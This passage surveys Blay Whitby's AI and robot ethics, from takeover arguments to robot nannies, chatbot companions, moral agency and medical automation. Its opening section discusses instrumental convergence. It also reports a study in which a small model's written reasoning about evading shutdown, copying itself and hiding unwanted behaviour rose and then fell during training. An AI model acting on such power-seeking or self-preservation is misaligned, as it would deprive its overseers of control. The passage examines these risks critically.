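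Bostrom called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that staying in existence and acquiring resources, among other things, help with so many goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If he is right, Whitby and Oliver were wrong to treat the desire for power as a human motive that writers had projected onto machines. But Bostrom's qualifications partly support their point about effort. He accepted that an agent might not find gathering resources worth the effort if it lacked technology that made this easy or had equally powerful competitors. A program that can copy itself might also have little reason to preserve any particular copy.

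Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would help agents achieve many different goals with the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting a takeover would have to show that machines are likely to want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would disempower humanity to get it.

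This is a stronger defence of Whitby and Oliver's conclusion than the one they gave, but it depends on machines having values that restrain them. Omohundro's robot has no values besides chess. Thorstad argues that current models do have restraining values, partly on the evidence that GPT-4o answered no when asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the power to act.

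Philosophers also disagree about self-preservation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Gallow's conclusion that people should not give "better than even odds" to an agent promoting its own survival. Gallow also found a bias towards choices that keep more options open, so the analysis does not remove the worry about power.

Researchers can now test some of this on real models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examined a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at sixteen points in its later training. The model was given the same 76 tasks each time, and another AI model judged whether its answers showed reasoning that involved, for example, evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. Such reasoning appeared in 25.0% of responses after the model had learned from example answers. The rate rose to 46.1% early in the next main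 stage, in which the model earned rewards for answers that a computer could check, as in mathematics, and fell to 11.8% (nine of 76 tasks) by the end of that stage.

The result gives some support to both sides. Whitby and Oliver saw "no reason at all" to suppose that machines would acquire such motives automatically. This now looks too confident, since some of the reasoning appeared even though the rewards were for things like correct mathematics. But more training against a goal eventually made such reasoning rarer.

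But the experiment covers only what the model wrote, and a model trained on human text may repeat ideas about machines that resist shutdown without having that goal. The scores are also uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average and on only 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this family of models and these tasks.

### Precautions

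Whitby and Oliver did not think that the low probability of a takeover justified complacency. They treated the problem as crime prevention, denying machines the motive, means and opportunity to take over. In *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, the section that shares the paper's title, they recommended failsafes, ethical programming and, perhaps most importantly, keeping humans as the final arbiters in decisions.

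They also wanted limits on how widespread intelligent machines become, and close scrutiny of any government order requiring citizens to use a particular technology. When they presented the paper, someone objected that technology was already everywhere and no takeover seemed imminent. They agreed that the many electric motors in an ordinary home are harmless. But machines that run software and communicate with one another can acquire new functions much faster than a motor.

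In the last section, *A metaphor*, they compared a takeover to a game of chess, then explained that the comparison fails because the real world has no closed board or fixed moves and the opponent may have no wish to play. They advised against connecting machines to the world "without good reason and confidence" and against giving machines the desire to start playing.

Omohundro's chess robot shows why the advice about desire is hard to follow. Designers can leave out any wish for power and still give the machine a goal that makes power useful. Keeping a human as final arbiter is also a weaker safeguard if the machine has a reason to get around that person. The advice about connection therefore matters more, because a machine with few ways to act can do little, whatever its motives. Developers now routinely connect language models to the internet and other software because this makes the models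 more useful. That may count as a good reason, but Whitby and Oliver also asked for confidence, and a test of 76 written answers provides little of it.

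## Machines as moral advisers, companions and carers

Whitby and Oliver wanted people to remain the final decision-makers. In papers published between 2007 and 2015, Whitby examined ordinary situations in which people might give up that role, such as a clinic relying on a program's advice or a robot minding children at home.

### Moral judgements from a machine

By 2007 developers had tried to introduce programs that advised on patient care and entitlement to social benefits. Some offered ethical advice to medical professionals. These programs raise tangled moral questions. In *Computing Machinery and Morality* (2007), Whitby proposed replacing these questions with the clearer one of under what circumstances, if any, people would accept a moral judgement from a machine.

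The title echoes Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which Whitby reads as a study of human attitudes, and the method follows that reading. People who disagree about whether a machine can really judge anything can still use his question to discuss what will happen when it offers a judgement.

Whitby argued that people would accept moral judgements from machines in some circumstances. In *On Computable Morality* (2011), he wrote that machines were already giving moral advice, and even making moral decisions, in many contexts. People may also be more willing to trust computers because they appear to have no prejudices, though Whitby thought that programs carry the prejudices of their designers. He conceded that people rarely choose freely whose moral judgements to accept, because authority, religion and social expectations limit them. For example, a benefits clerk whose manager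 expects staff to follow a program's advice will probably follow it, even if the clerk disagrees.

Later experiments suggest that people are more reluctant than this. According to Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray found that people thought a machine unfit to make moral decisions even when it made the same decision as a human. Giving the machine an emotional voice did not help. People narrowly preferred an expert machine to an average doctor, and some were willing to let machines advise a human who made the decision. These findings fit Whitby's cautious answer fairly well. However, the experiments covered only what people say they prefer, and benefit applicants usually cannot choose who assesses their claims.

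The harder problem is that people can accept a judgement they ought to reject. Whitby knew this and warned against treating the fact that computers make such decisions as evidence that they should. In 2011 he also separated whether people could build a moral adviser from whether they should. So his replacement question shows that the matter is urgent, but it does not help decide which judgements deserve acceptance.

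Klenk (2019) gave one reason for doubt: the machine's designers decide which values it applies and how, so someone who takes its advice is relying on people they have never met and cannot question. Human advisers get their values from somewhere too, but a patient can ask a doctor for reasons or go to a different one. A single program, however, could advise every hospital in a country and repeat the same mistake in all of them.

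Whitby thought the choice of technology mattered here, because conventional rule-based programs may be more predictable than other kinds of AI. This counts against using language models as moral advisers, since nobody wrote the rules they follow.

### Abusive users and robot nannies

People can become very abusive towards computers and robots, particularly human-like ones. In *Sometimes it's hard to be a robot* (2008), Whitby expected robots to become common in homes and asked their designers to take a position on three questions:

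- Is it acceptable to treat a human-like machine in ways that would be wrong if the victim were human?
- If so, how much sexual or violent "abuse" of the machine should other people allow before they censure the abuser?
- Is it ethical for designers to try to "design out" abusive behaviour?

In "Sometimes it's hard to be a robot", Whitby called for debate and wanted the conclusions put into professional codes urgently. Alan Dix, a computer scientist, pointed out in his *Response to "Sometimes it's hard to be a robot"* (2008) that Whitby treated people, not the robot, as the potential victims of robot abuse. Whitby mostly asked whether the abuse directly or indirectly harms other people, and he considered only towards the end whether a design might also lead to bad effects on the user.

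If the harm falls on other people, the argument needs evidence that someone who beats a robot becomes more likely to beat a person. Beating a robot could also make this less likely, if it gave violent people a harmless outlet. Thimbleby (2008), in another reply, complained that robot ethics was a "seductive mix of fiction and reality" and needed a more rigorous framework.

A robot designed to cry when someone hit it might discourage further abuse, but its crying would give the false impression that it felt pain.

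Whitby's next paper was about children. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Sharkey and Sharkey had warned that companies were developing childcare robots with the long-term aim of replacing human carers. They feared that a baby left almost entirely with a robot would show signs of neglect, or even develop an attachment disorder, because the robot could not respond subtly enough.

Whitby agreed with the Sharkeys in "Oversold, Unregulated, and Unethical" (2010), and described how childcare robots would get into homes. Parents would start with good intentions and perhaps limit the time a child spent alone with the robot, but long working hours would gradually lead them to relax those limits. A machine could then end up bringing up the child without anyone having decided that it should. The Sharkeys replied to Whitby and the other commentators in "Robot nannies get a wheel in the door" (2010),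 and accepted that this was more likely than their own suggestion that manufacturers would make false claims.

The harm from a robot nanny falls on the child, who uses it but does not buy it. Whitby thought that without guidelines, commercial pressure would "encourage unethical lines of development". He wanted professional codes to slow the manufacture of robot nannies until they were properly regulated. He also wanted professional bodies to stop manufacturers from putting all the blame on parents, since society had been poor at holding designers and programmers responsible for their products.

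Another commentator, Movellan, thought even suggesting guidelines was offensive to parents and teachers. He compared it to the early rule requiring a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. The Sharkeys replied that most parents want the best for their children but that common sense can be misled.

Joanna Bryson raised a more awkward problem for Whitby in the same debate. She expected manufacturers to avoid legal trouble by selling an appealing robot for entertainment only, perhaps with a disclaimer on the box, and leaving parents to discover that it could mind a child. A code for childcare robots would not apply to such a product unless it covered any robot that a small child might become attached to, which could be a large group. In one study that the Sharkeys cited, toddlers aged 18 to 24 months gradually came to treat a robot "more as a peer than as a toy".

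### Companions for adults

In 2011 Whitby contributed *Do you want a robot lover?* to a collection on robot ethics whose topics included the risks of forming emotional bonds with robots. Most of the artificial companions people talk to today are chatbots, and researchers have begun to measure their effects.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Voice at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence on the chatbot, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day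 tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less with other people.

This resembles the gradual slide that Whitby feared with nannies. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so the loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The experiment is also about a general-purpose chatbot, and it is weak evidence about small children or physical robots.

For people who receive care, guaranteed contact with people may matter more than limits on contact with machines. In *How concerned should we be about carebots* (University of Oxford, 2025), Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI accepted that a chatty robot might be a good conversational partner, but thought access to compassionate human support was still crucial.

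### What a machine lacks

If a robot nanny let a child come to harm, it would be odd to blame the robot. Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, tried to explain why. They defined a moral agent as one that people can appropriately hold responsible for its actions and their consequences. Producing the right result is not enough, because a moral agent must also act for the right reasons and by the right means. They set five conditions:

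- It belongs to a community of moral agents and has a body suited to the actions for which people hold it responsible.
- It is alive, in the sense that it continually produces and maintains itself. It need not have evolved or have a conventional biological make-up.
- It has sophisticated concepts, including an explicit concept of morality, and can reflect on whether its own thoughts and deeds are right.
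- It is aware of itself as the one who acted.
- It can show others that it is a moral agent through signs, such as gestures or pictures if not language.

Parthemore and Whitby believed that these conditions were necessary but not sufficient, and that anyone who considers a machine a moral agent even though it fails one of them has to explain why. They discussed LIDA, a computer model of the mind that its developers described as having a "volitional self", and found it unclear whether a system based on it was alive or had the right kind of concepts. They knew of no machine that met the standard, though they thought one was possible in principle.

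In 2012 machines fell so far short of most of the conditions that it hardly mattered which ones they failed. It matters now because language models use signs fluently and can derive a moral principle from examples and apply it to a new case. Life and a suitable body are now the conditions that most clearly exclude them, while people disagree about whether they are self-aware.

Life is also the hardest condition to defend. Parthemore and Whitby took it from the linguist Jordan Zlatev, who argued that things can have meaning only for living systems, because only they have values of their own, rooted in self-preservation. One could ask why a machine that understood morality and knew what it had done would also need to maintain its own body. A possible reply is that there is little point in blaming something if nothing can go well or badly for it.

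They refused to turn the conditions into a pass-or-fail test, such as the "Moral Turing Test" that Colin Allen and colleagues had proposed. Nobody gives people such a general test, and they thought giving one would be grossly unethical because others could draw far too many conclusions from a single failure. They preferred to map an agent's moral concepts. For example, someone who understands lying can see that cheating on this year's taxes is a form of lying, that a person can lie about a lie, and that leaving out a fact differs from stating a false one.

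### Kicking a robot dog

Parthemore and Whitby thought that people should treat some machines, in a limited way, as if they were moral agents, although no machine was one. They called this taking the "moral stance". Their example was AIBO, a robot dog that Sony made from 1999 to 2006. They claimed that kicking an AIBO is immoral in a way that abusing a laptop is not.

The reason is that the AIBO resembles a dog. Its behaviour matters more than its looks, and its role matters most, because Sony sold it to fill a dog's place in its owner's life. They added that it makes no difference whether people who kick robots go on to kick dogs, because the act is wrong in itself. This is a clear change from 2008, when Whitby mostly asked about harm to others, and the argument no longer depends on evidence about how abusers behave later.

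The new argument has its own difficulties. If kicking an AIBO is wrong only because it reminds people of kicking a dog, it is hard to see how the act can be wrong in itself, particularly if the owner does it alone. The comparison also fits badly with moral agency, because nobody holds a dog responsible for its actions as they would a person, and people object to kicking dogs because dogs suffer. Philosophers call a being whose welfare matters in this way a moral patient, and John Basl argued in the same conference volume that current machines are not moral patients either. Kicking an AIBO does seem to me to show something unpleasant about the person who does it, but that is a more modest claim.

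Parthemore and Whitby gave the opposite advice about military robots. A drone does not resemble an animal, but people call it "autonomous", and they may then blame it for what it does. Engineers may use the word to mean only that no human is directly controlling the machine at that moment, while philosophers often mean something much closer to moral agency. Parthemore and Whitby also criticised journalists who write that a drone killed someone, because this leaves out the soldier who used it. They wanted armies to settle in advance how to divide responsibility among the operator, the manufacturer and the commanders.

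The two pieces of advice are consistent. An owner gives up very little by showing restraint towards a robot dog, but treating a drone as responsible lets people escape blame for a death.

### Rules for people

Whitby had already helped to draft rules based on the same view of responsibility. The group that drafted them met in September 2010 at a retreat run by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017, *Principles of robotics*). The document lists its authors alphabetically and does not identify who wrote what, so Whitby shares responsibility for the text but nobody can credit him with a particular rule.

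The group rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots how to behave, and addressed the people who design, sell and use them. The five rules are roughly as follows:

1. Do not design robots as weapons, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law.
3. Make robots safe and secure, like other products.
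4. Do not use the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users, and make it clear that a robot is a machine.
5. Make it possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

For the fifth rule, the group suggested a register like the one for cars. Someone harmed by a robot would then know whom to approach first, even if the designer and the user turned out to share the fault.

The *Principles* describe robots simply as tools and always hold a human responsible if a robot breaks the law, whereas Parthemore and Whitby's paper allows that a machine could be a moral agent. This difference has no practical effect as long as no such machine exists. The *Principles* are more permissive about weapons than one might expect from the paper, since their exception for national security covers the military robots that worried Parthemore and Whitby most.

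The group found the fourth rule the hardest to express and spent a great deal of time on its wording. They did not want to ban robots that seem to have feelings, because a robot toy can comfort someone who cannot keep a pet. But they feared that a manufacturer would tell an attached owner that the robot has needs, and then charge for them. Their rule would therefore guarantee users a way to find out what the robot really is. This would help most adults, but it is weakest for the users who most need protection, such as toddlers, who cannot look up a robot in a database, and people with dementia, who may forget the answer.

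### Medicine and the lessons of aviation

Whitby (2015) applied these ideas to hospitals in *Automating medicine the ethical way*, a chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's *Machine Medical Ethics*. He expected automation to arrive in small steps, each an improvement that would seem old-fashioned to oppose, until doctors had much less influence over medical decisions. He compared doctors to the frog that supposedly stays in slowly heated water, though he doubted that the story was true.

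Aviation had been through a similar change. In 1947 most airline pilots came from the military, and they resisted automation because they thought it would stop them from using their initiative. Whitby thought pilots accepted autopilots partly because they could switch them off. They accepted later changes because the industry could show that flying had become safer. He wanted medicine to demand the same kind of evidence.

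On modern Airbus aircraft, computers can ignore a pilot's command if it would put the plane in danger. This should have made flying much safer, but it helped less than expected. Pilots came to trust the automation too much. It also distributed their work unevenly, leaving too much of it for critical moments, and Whitby cited the 1995 crash of an American Airlines flight in Colombia as an example. He concluded that doctors need training in handling automation, including how to take over from a failing system, and that hospitals should release experienced doctors from some of their normal work to help design the systems.

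It may be difficult to notice when an AI system has failed. An ordinary program that goes wrong usually freezes or produces nonsense. Whitby warned in 2015 that an AI system can give a nearly correct answer and support it with a plausible argument, so that only a specialist would spot the mistake. He therefore wanted a human specialist to give a second opinion, and he worried about hospitals using AI to replace skilled staff with less skilled ones. His description of these mistakes fits today's language models well.

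That safeguard depends on the specialist being able to tell when the machine is wrong. If a system became more accurate than the doctors who checked it, the doctors might overrule more correct answers than mistaken ones. In keeping with Whitby's own demand for evidence, hospitals could test this by comparing what happens to patients with and without the human check.

Whitby argued that a doctor who overrules the system is clearly responsible for the decision, but that the system's designers and builders share the responsibility if its bad advice harms a patient. He cited the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients over two years because of a software error. Doctors, pilots and aircraft mechanics need licences, but the people who write medical software do not. Whitby wanted these programmers to meet the ethical standards of medicine instead of those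 of their own industry.

He nevertheless preferred light regulation that develops with experience, as it had in aviation. This works if people report their mistakes, so he also recommended that investigators of medical accidents try to prevent the next one without assigning blame. But he insisted that doctors must not escape responsibility by blaming the computer. These two aims can conflict, because doctors who expect to be held responsible have a reason not to report mistakes. Hospitals could reduce the conflict by keeping safety investigations separate from disciplinary and legal proceedings, but doctors would need to trust that separation to last.
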